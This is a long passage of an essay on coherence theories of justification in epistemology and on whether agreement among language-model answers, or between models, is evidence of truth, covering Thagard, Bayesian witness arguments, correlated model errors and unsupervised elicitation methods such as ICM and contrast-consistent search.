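Elgin points out that readers of a novel need only glance up to see that they are not in a nineteenth-century drawing room, however coherent the story. But she argues that perception doesn't have this authority from the start. People learn over time that accounts based on some kinds of observation hold up in later experience, so an observation can overturn a theory only when there are reasons to trust it. Even on this view, those reasons depend on continued experience.

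BonJour asked why coherence could raise a belief's credibility but not create it, and later philosophers answered with results from probability theory. Van Cleve raises a separate difficulty, that agreement among witnesses is evidence only if they really testified. It would mean little if the courtroom were in a dream or a novel. Someone who relies on coherence must therefore already know that they have the experiences and memories in question. It is easy to know what answers a language model gave, because the software records every one, but it is hard to know whether those answers have any connection with the facts.

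Susan Haack's *foundherentism* holds that experience and mutual support among beliefs both contribute to justification. She compares justification to a crossword. Experience corresponds to the clues, which give an entry some initial support, and crossing entries can strengthen or weaken that support. A solver may change an answer that seemed right because it doesn't fit the others.

The comparison also shows what is lost without clues. Someone could fill a three-by-three grid with BIT, ICE and TEN, which read the same across and down. TOE, ORE and EEL fit just as well. If the clue for the middle row is "frozen water", only the first set works, but no one could tell this from how the letters cross.

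According to BonJour, Haack does not explain how an experience can support a particular belief. For Haack, the evidence is that a person is in the state someone would normally be in when looking at, say, a rabbit. But someone who doesn't know what rabbits look like could have the same experience without any reason to believe that a rabbit is there. Haack's crossword analogy leaves out the step from experience to belief, because crossword clues are already in words.

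### Thagard's constraints

Paul Thagard's theory is the closest in form to belief repair. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, define coherence precisely enough for a computer to calculate it. They start with a set of elements, such as propositions, and link some of them in pairs. If two elements fit together, for instance because one explains the other, there is a *positive constraint* between them, which is satisfied when both are accepted or both are rejected. If two elements conflict, there is a *negative constraint*, which is satisfied when exactly one is accepted. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent division into accepted and rejected elements is the one that maximises

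W = total weight of the satisfied constraints.

In a small example with invented weights, rain would explain both the wet roof and the wet lawn, while a sprinkler would explain only the wet lawn. Each of these three explanatory links has weight 1. Rain and the sprinkler compete, so a negative constraint of weight 2 connects them. The last column adds 0.5 for each accepted observation (the wet roof or the wet lawn).

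| Accepted | W | W with priority for observations |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet roof, wet lawn | 4 | 5.0 |
| Sprinkler, wet lawn | 4 | 4.5 |
| Rain, wet roof | 4 | 4.5 |
| Sprinkler | 4 | 4.0 |
| All four | 3 | 4.0 |

If observations get no priority, four divisions of the elements into accepted and rejected are equally coherent. One accepts that the sprinkler ran and denies that anything is wet. It is the opposite of the sensible answer on every element.

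Such an opposite always exists because each constraint requires only that two elements be on the same side or on different sides, so swapping the sides leaves W unchanged. With this definition of coherence, negating every belief produces an equally coherent alternative unless something favours particular elements. *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, a 2025 paper that applies Thagard's method to language models, likewise notes that context matters in deciding which side to accept.

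Thagard and Verbeurgt call a problem *pure* if it favours no elements. A *foundational* problem guarantees that certain elements are accepted, and a *discriminating* problem favours some elements but can still reject them. They class the coherence theories implemented on computers as discriminating. In the rain example, the extra 0.5 makes the sensible answer the best one, but the observation of a wet roof could still be rejected as a mistake if it conflicted with enough other evidence.

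Thagard's full theory has seven principles. Hypotheses cohere with what they explain, but less strongly when an explanation needs many of them. Similar explanations of similar evidence cohere with each other. Contradictory propositions conflict, and so do unconnected hypotheses that explain the same fact. Coherence works equally in both directions, and whether to accept a proposition depends on how well it coheres with the rest. The remaining principle, *data priority*, gives propositions that describe observations "a degree of acceptability on their own". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies the theory as weak foundationalism because of this principle.

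Thagard and Verbeurgt answer the charge of circular reasoning by pointing out that their program adjusts all the elements at once, so it never uses one belief to establish another and then the second to establish the first. They recognise that this doesn't show the result is true. For that they rely on observations and experiments, which the world partly causes. People can't choose what they see, and experiments often fail to give the results scientists want.

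A theory can cohere with good observations and still be false. Thagard (2006), in *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge*, gives the example of the phlogiston theory, which explained burning and rusting by a substance that materials release. It was false, but it was the best explanation available for most of the eighteenth century. As a stricter test, Thagard proposes that a theory is probably at least approximately true if it explains more and more facts and scientists also discover its underlying mechanism. The germ theory of disease passed this test when biologists discovered how viruses enter cells and copy themselves, whereas nobody ever found a mechanism for phlogiston.

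The evidence for the mechanism has to be independent of the theory it explains. REFLEX also looks for deeper reasons for an answer, but the same model supplies every layer of reasons, so the additional ones support the answer much less than an independent discovery would.

### A model's answers in the place of observations

Thagard's problem resembles the solver's but differs in two ways. A positive constraint between "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle has a tail" would count against accepting the second statement and rejecting the first, whereas BeliefBank's rule allows this because other animals have tails too. Thagard and Verbeurgt's basic definition also links only two elements at a time, while many of REFLEX's rules have two premises and a conclusion, though Thagard reports that there are ways to convert larger constraints into pairs.

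The more important similarity is that both methods favour some elements before considering how they fit together. Thagard favours observations. In belief repair, the solver incurs a penalty for changing any of the model's raw answers, so those answers take the place of observations. Whether this role is justified depends on whether the world influences the answers as it influences observations.

One can reply that a language model does have contact with the world, though indirectly. Zoologists examined whales and wrote that they have lungs, other people repeated it, and the model learned from the resulting text. There is evidence that such answers carry information, since in the BeliefBank tests a "yes" from Macaw-Large made a sentence more than five times as likely to be true. These beliefs are therefore not completely out of contact with the world, which is enough to answer the isolation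 objection in its extreme form.

But people also write down their mistakes, and others copy them. Many people believe that the colour red enrages bulls, although bulls respond to the movement of the cape. A model trained on their writing might affirm that red enrages bulls, that matadors use a red cape for this reason, and that a bull would ignore a blue one. The three answers support one another, so a solver would leave them unchanged. By Elgin's test, their coherence would give us no reason to accept them, because a shared misconception explains it better than truth does.

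Both replies are correct, but they support different conclusions. The link through human text shows that a model's answers can deserve some initial weight, but not that they deserve it on every subject. An average over many subjects hides the ones where the text is wrong. Kassner and colleagues could calculate the average only because they had labels that didn't come from the model.

Data priority also gives weight to propositions because of where they come from, whereas a solver weights answers by the model's confidence in them. In REFLEX, a sweeping generalisation can have more weight than a simple fact, though both come from the same model. Having a language model judge how sentences fit together, as well as whether they are true, doesn't remove this dependence on the model. In *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025), a language model extracts the main propositions from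 a text and judges several times which ones cohere, and software takes the median of its judgments. Taking the median reduces the effect of occasional errors, but not of an error the model makes every time.

People also keep making new observations, which can contradict a theory that everyone accepts. Someone who doubts that red enrages bulls can watch what happens when a matador uses a blue cape. Asking the model more questions about bulls only produces more answers based on the same training text.

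## When agreement among beliefs is evidence of their truth

Agreement between separate sources can be strong evidence, although more answers based on the same training text may add nothing. C. I. Lewis gave the standard example in 1946, describing "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Any one of them might be lying or mistaken, but each could have told a very large number of false stories, so several are very unlikely to arrive separately at the same one.

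Lewis thought that agreement among witnesses is evidence of truth only under two conditions. The witnesses must be independent because, as he pointed out, unreliable witnesses don't make a story more likely to be true by agreeing on it beforehand. Each report must also have some *credibility*, meaning that the report alone makes its content at least slightly more probable.

BonJour accepted the first condition but rejected the second. He wrote that Lewis's own example shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". If he was right, coherence could justify beliefs that had no support before anyone compared them, and a coherence theory would not have to become weak foundationalism.

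### What each report adds

Probability theory can settle the dispute once the two conditions are stated exactly. Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, before anyone speaks, and each witness is twice as likely to assert the claim if it is true as if it is false. One report doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of about 0.18. A second independent report doubles them again to 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31.

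| Reports that the claim is true | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| One | 0.18 |
| Two independent reports | 0.31 |
| Ten independent reports | 0.99 |
| One report and nine copies of it | 0.18 |
| Ten independent reports with no credibility | 0.10 |

Ten weak witnesses can make an unlikely claim almost certain if they report independently. If nine of them only repeat what the first said, their reports add no evidence, because they would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, credits Alvin Goldman with showing this.

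The last row of the table is BonJour's case. It meets two conditions:

1. Once we know whether the claim is true, learning what one witness said makes the other's report neither more nor less likely. This is *conditional independence*.
2. Neither report, taken alone, changes the probability of the claim. This is *zero credibility*.

Let A be the claim and E₁ and E₂ the two reports, and write P(E₁ | A) for the probability of the first report if A is true. Under the first condition, Bayes's theorem gives

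odds of A after both reports = odds of A before × [P(E₁ | A) ÷ P(E₁ | not A)] × [P(E₂ | A) ÷ P(E₂ | not A)].

The second condition implies that each witness is as likely to assert A when it is false as when it is true. Both fractions therefore equal 1, and the odds don't change. Adding witnesses only adds factors of 1. Michael Huemer published a proof of this in 1997 for witnesses who say the same thing. Olsson extended it to witnesses whose reports differ but support each other, such as one report that a suspect has a gun and another that the suspect is a professional criminal.

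So, given these definitions, Lewis was right that agreement can increase credibility but can't create it. Olsson notes that agreement also adds nothing when witnesses are perfectly reliable, because one report from such a witness is already conclusive.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roche defends BonJour by taking "no credibility" to mean that a report leaves its content with a probability of 0.5. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and a witness's report raises the probability that one of them is guilty from 0.1 to 0.5. The report is as likely to be false as true, but a second independent report like it would raise the probability to 0.9. These witnesses therefore have considerable credibility in Lewis's sense.

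### Huemer's second thoughts

Huemer later decided that the 1997 proof does not refute coherentism. Huemer's *Weak Bayesian Coherentism* (2007) derives a condition under which two sources with no individual credibility can still raise the probability of what they both report. Huemer's *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of a 2011 paper, explains that conditional independence was meant only to exclude witnesses who copy each other, and that a weaker condition is enough. Given that the first witness asserts a claim, the second must be more likely to assert it if it is true than if it is false.

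For example, suppose that a claim has a probability of 0.1 and that each of two witnesses asserts it half of the time, whether or not it is true. Both assert it 40% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. One report alone leaves the probability at 0.1, but two agreeing reports double the odds and raise the probability to 0.18. Agreement is then evidence for the claim even though neither report is evidence on its own, as BonJour wanted.

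With these numbers, though, both witnesses also fail to assert the claim 40% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Oddly, this means that if neither of them asserts it, that is equally good evidence that it is true. Huemer shows that the weaker conditions always have a consequence of this kind.

To avoid this, Huemer changes the definition of zero credibility. Under the new definition, a witness's report has zero credibility if it leaves the probability of the claim unchanged when the other witness does not confirm the report. All of BonJour's claims are then compatible, and silence is no longer evidence for the claim.

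But the new definition meets Lewis's requirement. If the first witness's report leaves a claim's probability unchanged when the second witness fails to confirm it, and raises that probability when the second witness confirms it, then the report raises the probability on average. Someone who has heard only the first witness should therefore already be a little more confident in the claim. Huemer, who still finds coherentism implausible, concludes only that probability theory alone does not refute it.

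### Whether the more coherent of two sets is more probable

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that the more coherent of two sets of beliefs is often not the more likely to be true. They used a detective story, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a simpler example. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These statements fit together poorly, since most birds fly. Rick then says that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how Jane and Carl could both be right.

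The three statements are more coherent than the first two alone. But the first two are true whenever all three are, so the larger set can't be more probable than the smaller one. Klein and Warfield concluded that greater coherence does not make truth more likely.

Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson replied in 2002 that this compares the wrong probabilities. Besides the content of the statements, we know that three people made them, and the third report is new evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the animals Tweety might be are birds and half cannot fly, but only 2% are flightless birds, and half of those are penguins. Before anyone speaks, Jane's and Carl's statements have a 2% chance of both being true, and all three statements have a 1% chance. Suppose also that the reports are independent and that each is ten times as likely to be made if it is true as if it is false. After Jane and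 Carl report, the chance that both their statements are true is 17%. After Rick reports too, the chance that all three statements are true is 48%.

The result depends on how credible the reports are. If each report were only twice as likely to be made when true as when false, the larger set would have a probability of 3.9%, below the 4.0% that the smaller set had before Rick spoke.

It also depends on Rick being a separate source, whereas REFLEX prompts a model to explain its own answers. If a model generates "Tweety is a penguin" only because it has already generated "Tweety is a flightless bird", the explanation makes its beliefs more coherent without providing a third report, so Klein and Warfield's argument applies in full.

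### The impossibility theorems

Bovens and Olsson showed that a more coherent set can be more probable. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) later proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent set is more probable, even in favourable conditions. Both proofs assume that the reports are credible and conditionally independent. They also assume that the sets being compared have equally reliable sources, because otherwise the less coherent set might be more probable due to its better sources. In both, coherence depends only on the probabilities of the statements and their combinations, not on who made them.

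Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of three statements that are equally likely to be all true before anyone reports them. The sets differ in how many statements are likely to be false when not all are true. The following invented numbers illustrate how the proof works.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reports: all three true | 10% | 10% |
| Before the reports: exactly one false | 20% | 10% |
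| Before the reports: exactly two false | 20% | 60% |
| Before the reports: all three false | 50% | 20% |
| All true, after reports twice as likely if true | 32% | 31% |
| All true, after reports ten times as likely if true | 82% | 86% |

When witnesses are highly reliable, it is very unlikely that two or three of the reports are false. Any error is most likely to be a single false report, which is twice as likely in the first set, so the second set is more likely to be true. When witnesses are weak, the chance of two false reports still matters, and the first set is more likely to be true.

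No measure of coherence can rank these two sets without failing. If it ranks the first as more coherent, highly reliable witnesses are a counterexample, and if it ranks the second as more coherent, weak witnesses are. Ranking them equally also fails, because Bovens and Hartmann require equally coherent sets to be equally probable.

Olsson's proof uses two witnesses who say the same thing. Tomoji Shogenji's well-known measure of coherence divides the probability that two statements are both true by the product of their separate probabilities. If both witnesses name the same suspect out of ten, the score is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 10. If they name the same suspect out of two, the score is only 2, because the agreement is less striking.

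Suppose each witness is either reliable and names the culprit, or unreliable and names a suspect at random. If each has a 50% chance of being reliable, the suspect they both name is guilty with probability 93% when there are ten suspects and 90% when there are two. The reports with ten suspects are more coherent, and here they are also more likely to be true. But if each witness has only a 10% chance of being reliable, the probabilities are 33% and 60%, so the order reverses. Olsson proves that for any coherence measure that gives different scores to different cases of full agreement, there is a chance of reliability that makes the less coherent case more probable.

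This proof does not apply to a measure that gives every case of full agreement the same score. Olsson and David Glass proposed one such measure, which divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is. Bovens and Hartmann's theorem still applies to this measure.

According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Against Coherence*, Olsson considers a link with truth essential to the concept of coherence, and therefore concludes that there is no such thing as coherence. But the theorems leave the witness calculation intact, so another credible and independent report of the same claim still makes the claim more probable. The theorems rule out a general rule that the more coherent of two sets is more probable, other things being equal.

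### Replies to the theorems

Huemer objects to the meaning of "other things being equal" in the theorems. The two sets in the table are equally likely beforehand to be wholly true, but the statements in the first have an average probability of 30%, against 37% in the second. Huemer argues that each statement's own starting probability should match too, since coherence doesn't determine it. The proofs fail under this added condition. For sets of three like these, it follows algebraically that neither set could overtake the other as reliability changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns, however, that philosophers who hold ever more things equal risk making coherence a sign of truth by definition.

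Huemer also doubts that coherence depends only on the content of the statements. One witness who asserts a claim twice produces the same statements as two witnesses who each assert it once, but only the two witnesses support the claim by agreeing. Most people think of coherence as a property of content, so Huemer's alternative would change the concept considerably. It would suit language models, where a list of consistent sentences may come from many sources or from one.

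Other philosophers accept the theorems and look for a weaker link with truth. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that, for almost all the established measures, higher coherence usually came with higher probability. Coherence could then be a useful but fallible rule of thumb. But the simulations keep the favourable assumptions about the sources, so they don't show that the rule works when sources share their errors. Roche proved that assuming a set to be coherent raises the probability of each statement in it, though the increase may be small.

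Ted Poston argues that BonJour's defeat is a product of the probabilistic framework and doesn't carry over to Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence. This may help someone asking what makes a belief reasonable, but it is less help to someone asking how often a system's answers are right, which is a question about frequencies. Poston also grants, in a passage quoted in Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation*, that coherence can't raise a belief's probability unless the data have some initial probability. Poston thinks that believing something already gives it some merit. The obvious objection is that a person could then cite their belief that the cat is on the mat as a reason to believe it.

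Olsson holds that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider beliefs, even if coherent beliefs are not more likely to be true. For a language model, finding a contradiction would then be more informative than finding none.

### Whether one model's answers are separate witnesses

BeliefBank's solver and REFLEX's solver both add up a model's answers as if each were an independent report. Olsson counts reports on different statements as independent when each depends directly only on the fact it describes. Suppose we already know that whales have no gills. If a model's answers were independent, learning that it calls a whale a fish would not change how likely it is to say that whales have gills. But a model that calls a whale a fish is much more likely to say that whales have gills, because one mistaken idea can produce both answers.

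Asking each question in a new conversation keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones, but the same training still produced them all. Olsson notes that partly dependent reports can still support each other, though less strongly. So we would like to know how strongly a model's agreement with itself supports the truth of its answers once we account for their shared training.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studies the simplest case, where a model answers the same question many times. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The questions were four-option science questions at graduate level and competition mathematics problems. If the 50 answers were independent and even moderately credible, an answer that appeared 40 times would be almost certain to be right.

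On the science questions, the largest of the three models gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate overall, but its answers were less consistent. When it reasoned step by step, its answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong only 28% of the time. Greater agreement was associated with higher accuracy in all twelve comparisons, but the link was weak to moderate, and it was weakest on the science questions for the model with the most consistent answers.

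Some of the agreement had nothing to do with the subject. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the large model's most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 56% of them, and the mini model's did on 35%. Both models tended to avoid option D, whatever its content. Some questions may also have had wrong answer keys, which would make the models look worse than they were.

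A smaller check on three Claude models collected ten answers per question. The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of the science questions, and it was wrong on 36% of those questions. None of the three is among the strongest models of late 2026, so error rates may have fallen since. But repetition is only evidence of how strongly a model is disposed to give an answer.

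### Agreement between models

Agreement between different models might be better evidence of truth, since different companies train them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers to about 12,000. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on right answers anyway. In the first set, where questions had three wrong options, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against a third by chance. In the second, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

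Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Better models may therefore be more credible but less independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even greater overlap. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

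Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent witnesses a group of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their judgments with the majority view of 100 people. The estimate uses a standard formula from survey statistics,

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r),

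where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the effective number is about 2.2. However many models with the same correlation one added, it would never exceed 2.6.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy was 72%, so unanimity was informative. But if the models had been independent judges of the same individual accuracy, they would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. Their actual error rate of 9% was hundreds of times higher than that implies.

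Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two models both accept a false statement. If their error rates on false statements are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ (the Greek letter rho), the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap. Suppose each model wrongly accepts 20% of false statements. If their errors were independent, both models would accept 4% of false statements. With a correlation of 0.25, both would accept 8%. Gorbett and colleagues measured this average correlation between models' answers after correcting for a tendency to say "yes".

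The witness calculation can account for this. Suppose each model also accepts 80% of true statements, with the same correlation between models, and the claim starts with a probability of 0.1. One model's acceptance raises that probability to 0.31. A second model's acceptance would raise it to 0.64 if the models were independent, but raises it only to 0.49 when they are correlated.

Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families did little to stop both from accepting the same false statements. They tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets. With one of their methods of reading models' internal activations, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second method it rose slightly. The models' individual error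 rates mattered at least as much as the correlation.

### Shared errors that no contradiction reveals

Gorbett and colleagues also examined how many shared errors a consistency check could find. They paired each statement with one that is true exactly when the first is false, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error, and we can tell this without knowing which statement is true. The rate at which this happens is therefore a minimum for their rate of shared errors.

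But two models may both accept that sixty-one is larger and both deny that it is smaller. Each is then consistent and agrees with the other, but both are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues prove that this case cannot be distinguished from agreement on the truth without labels or further assumptions. On three of the datasets, after the correction for saying "yes" too often, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The lower bound provable from contradictions alone was only 2% to 11%.

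The guaranteed minimum also falls as models become more consistent, whether or not they become more accurate. A system trained to answer such pairs consistently will rarely accept both statements, so nearly all of its remaining errors will produce no contradiction. Belief repair has the same effect because it removes contradictions that would have exposed some errors, even when it does so by keeping the false statement.

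### Consistency with neighbouring facts

*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) appears to link coherence with truth more closely. It proposes that a model holds a belief more robustly if it also answers questions about related facts correctly. The study began with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, reduced accuracy to 33.8%.

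They then built a set of 2,000 facts that don't change over time, covering science, the arts, the social sciences and sports. Each fact has about eight neighbours, such as things one would need to know first or things that follow from it. A language model proposed the neighbours, and the team checked them, partly with expert annotators. The score for a fact is

score = share of correct answers to the main question × geometric mean of the shares of correct answers to its neighbours.

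If a model always answers the main question correctly and answers two neighbouring questions correctly 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

Xu and colleagues tested four models, each on facts it had answered correctly every time. They compared the 35% of facts with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. The table shows how much accuracy fell when other speakers in the prompt pushed a wrong answer.

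| Model | Fall for high-scoring facts (points) | Fall for low-scoring facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 16.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 18.7 | 28.3 |

The difference is substantial and appears in all four models, but it measures only resistance to pressure. Every belief in the comparison was correct to begin with, so the experiment can't show that high-scoring beliefs are more likely to be correct.

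The score compares every answer with a known correct one, so it also doesn't measure whether a model's answers agree with one another. A model that consistently described whales as fish with gills would score close to zero, even though its answers fit together. Nobody could calculate the score for a question whose answer was unknown. The study does support the claim that a model gives up a correct answer less easily when it also knows the surrounding facts.

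False beliefs may be just as hard to dislodge when neighbouring beliefs support them, but the experiment didn't test this. Xu and colleagues also trained a model on 100 facts it had got wrong, teaching it to keep the same answer in varied contexts. Under pressure, its accuracy on those facts averaged 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the best alternative training method. The team supplied the correct answers, and they warn that the same technique could make a model hold on to incorrect information despite evidence that should correct it.

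## Training a model on answers chosen for their agreement

Xu and colleagues trained their model on 100 facts for which they knew the right answers. Other researchers, working without an answer key, search for labels that agree with one another and then train the model on those labels as if they were correct. In several tests this worked about as well as training on correct labels, although it might seem likely to entrench the model's mistakes. Those tests are the strongest evidence that coherence can lead to truth.

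### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It starts with a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text, and a list of unlabelled statements. BeliefBank's solver begins with the model's answer to each statement and incurs a penalty for changing it. ICM has no such penalty. It looks for the whole set of true or false labels with the highest score:

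score = α × mutual predictability − number of inconsistent pairs.

*Mutual predictability* is the sum, over all the statements, of

log P(this statement's label | the statement and all the other labelled statements).

To calculate it, the software puts all but one of the labelled statements in the prompt and records the probability that the model gives to the remaining statement's label. If the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises, such as marking correct sums true and incorrect ones false, the model can predict each label from the rest.

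Suppose there are two arithmetic questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, which makes four statements to label. If all the labels are correct, the model might give each one a probability of 0.9, so mutual predictability is 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. If the labels are random and each has a probability of 0.5, it is −2.77. But if all four labels are "true", the pattern is even simpler, and the model might give each label a probability of 0.95. The total is then −0.21, so predictability alone would favour calling everything true.

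The consistency rule is meant to block this trivial solution. For questions and answers, the rule is that two different answers to the same question can't both be true, which the all-true labels break twice. With α = 1, their score falls to −2.21 and the correct labels win. But Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, which makes the penalty relatively small. The all-true labels would then score about −12 and the correct ones about −21. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score left many inconsistencies, so their software also repairs conflicts directly during the search:

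1. Give random labels to a few statements, usually eight.
2. Pick a statement, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If the new label conflicts with another, compare all the consistent ways to label the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the result if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, keep the result with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.
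5. Return to step 2.

The fourth step lets the search escape from a poor start. The search has a 61% chance of accepting a fall of 5 points when T is 10, its starting value, but less than a 1% chance when T is 1. When every statement was labelled at the outset, even with the model's own first answers, the search often got stuck with poor labels. Starting with eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately, because the search could correct them later.

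The rule that different answers to a question can't both be true still allows the software to label every answer false. Without the rule, uniform labels were rare on one set of questions but appeared almost every time when the task was to compare two responses. The rule for comparisons is stricter. Exactly one of "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can be true, so labelling both true or both false is inconsistent.

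### Results close to those from correct labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on ICM's labels and compared them with copies trained on correct labels. In one task, the models judged whether proposed solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K were correct. In another, they judged whether proposed answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which covers subjects people often have misconceptions about, were true. In a third, they saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to tell which the man wrote.

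| Task | Trained on correct labels | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

All figures are percentages of test questions answered correctly. When Wen and colleagues simply asked the untrained models the questions, the models got about 48% right on GSM8K and 60% on TruthfulQA.

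Many of the wrong answers in TruthfulQA are common misconceptions, such as the belief that red enrages bulls, so the model's training text probably contained them. If the most predictable labels had followed popular opinion, ICM should have done badly on this benchmark.

Llama's training text may also have contained the test questions with their answers. Wen and colleagues couldn't inspect it, but they point out that the models did poorly when asked directly, which would be surprising if they had memorised the answers. The researchers were suspicious of their own results, so they repeated the experiment after removing the labels from the data file, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

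Wen and colleagues found that labels as accurate as ICM's, but with the errors placed at random, worked substantially worse for training. Training's tolerance for some errors therefore doesn't fully explain ICM's results. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the remaining errors probably follow a pattern too, which would make them harder to detect by looking for disagreement.

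The author-gender task separates the effect of predictability from that of consistency. Five people labelled the same kind of pairs, and their labels always followed the rule that exactly one post in each pair is by a man, so a solver would have had nothing to repair. These people were right only about 60% of the time, while the model trained on ICM's labels was right 80% of the time. ICM did better because the model could predict each of ICM's labels from the others, and the patterns that made this possible were related to the authors' gender.

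Wen and colleagues also attribute most of ICM's success to predictability. When they removed the consistency rule, the best runs were often just as accurate, but more runs gave every example the same label. LoCo-LMs, by contrast, learn from rules and facts that people supply.

ICM can also replace human judgments about which of two responses is better. On a set of such comparisons called Alpaca, training on ICM's labels gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for labels from human annotators. Wen and colleagues then used ICM to train a version of the assistant Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as a version trained with human labels, doing better in chat and safety but worse in mathematics and coding. Another model graded these responses, so the comparison is weaker evidence about truth than the tests with answer keys.

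### A preference the model could not guess

Wen and colleagues tested the limits of their method, ICM, by inventing a person who likes poems about the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one used the word "sun", and counted that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

The intended labels were perfectly consistent and followed a simple rule. But labels based on the model's own standard for a good poem, which did not involve the sun, were also consistent and predictable, so nothing in ICM favored the intended ones.

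The task was impossible by design, since nobody could guess such a preference from the instruction. It still matters for factual questions because ICM's score is high when the labels follow a concept that the model uses readily, whether or not the labels are true. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, that concept happened to be close to correctness.

### Contrast-consistent search

An earlier method relied on consistency without mutual predictability. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth in a model's internal activations instead of its answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then trains a probe to turn the activations for the two statements into probabilities, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Training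 reduces the average over all the pairs of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could do this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01.

Swapping the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9 also gives a loss of 0.01. The probe can therefore separate the statements into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is true. Reversing every choice likewise left Thagard's measure of coherence unchanged. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave higher accuracy, which requires an answer key. They also describe a way to choose without one, using sentences joined by "and".

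Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their tendency to favour one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

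Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a model would satisfy the same consistency condition as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it. Take any such feature, for instance whether a question contains an even number of letters, and build a probe as follows:

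- If the number is even, set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0.
- If the number is odd, set p⁺ to 0 and p⁻ to 1.

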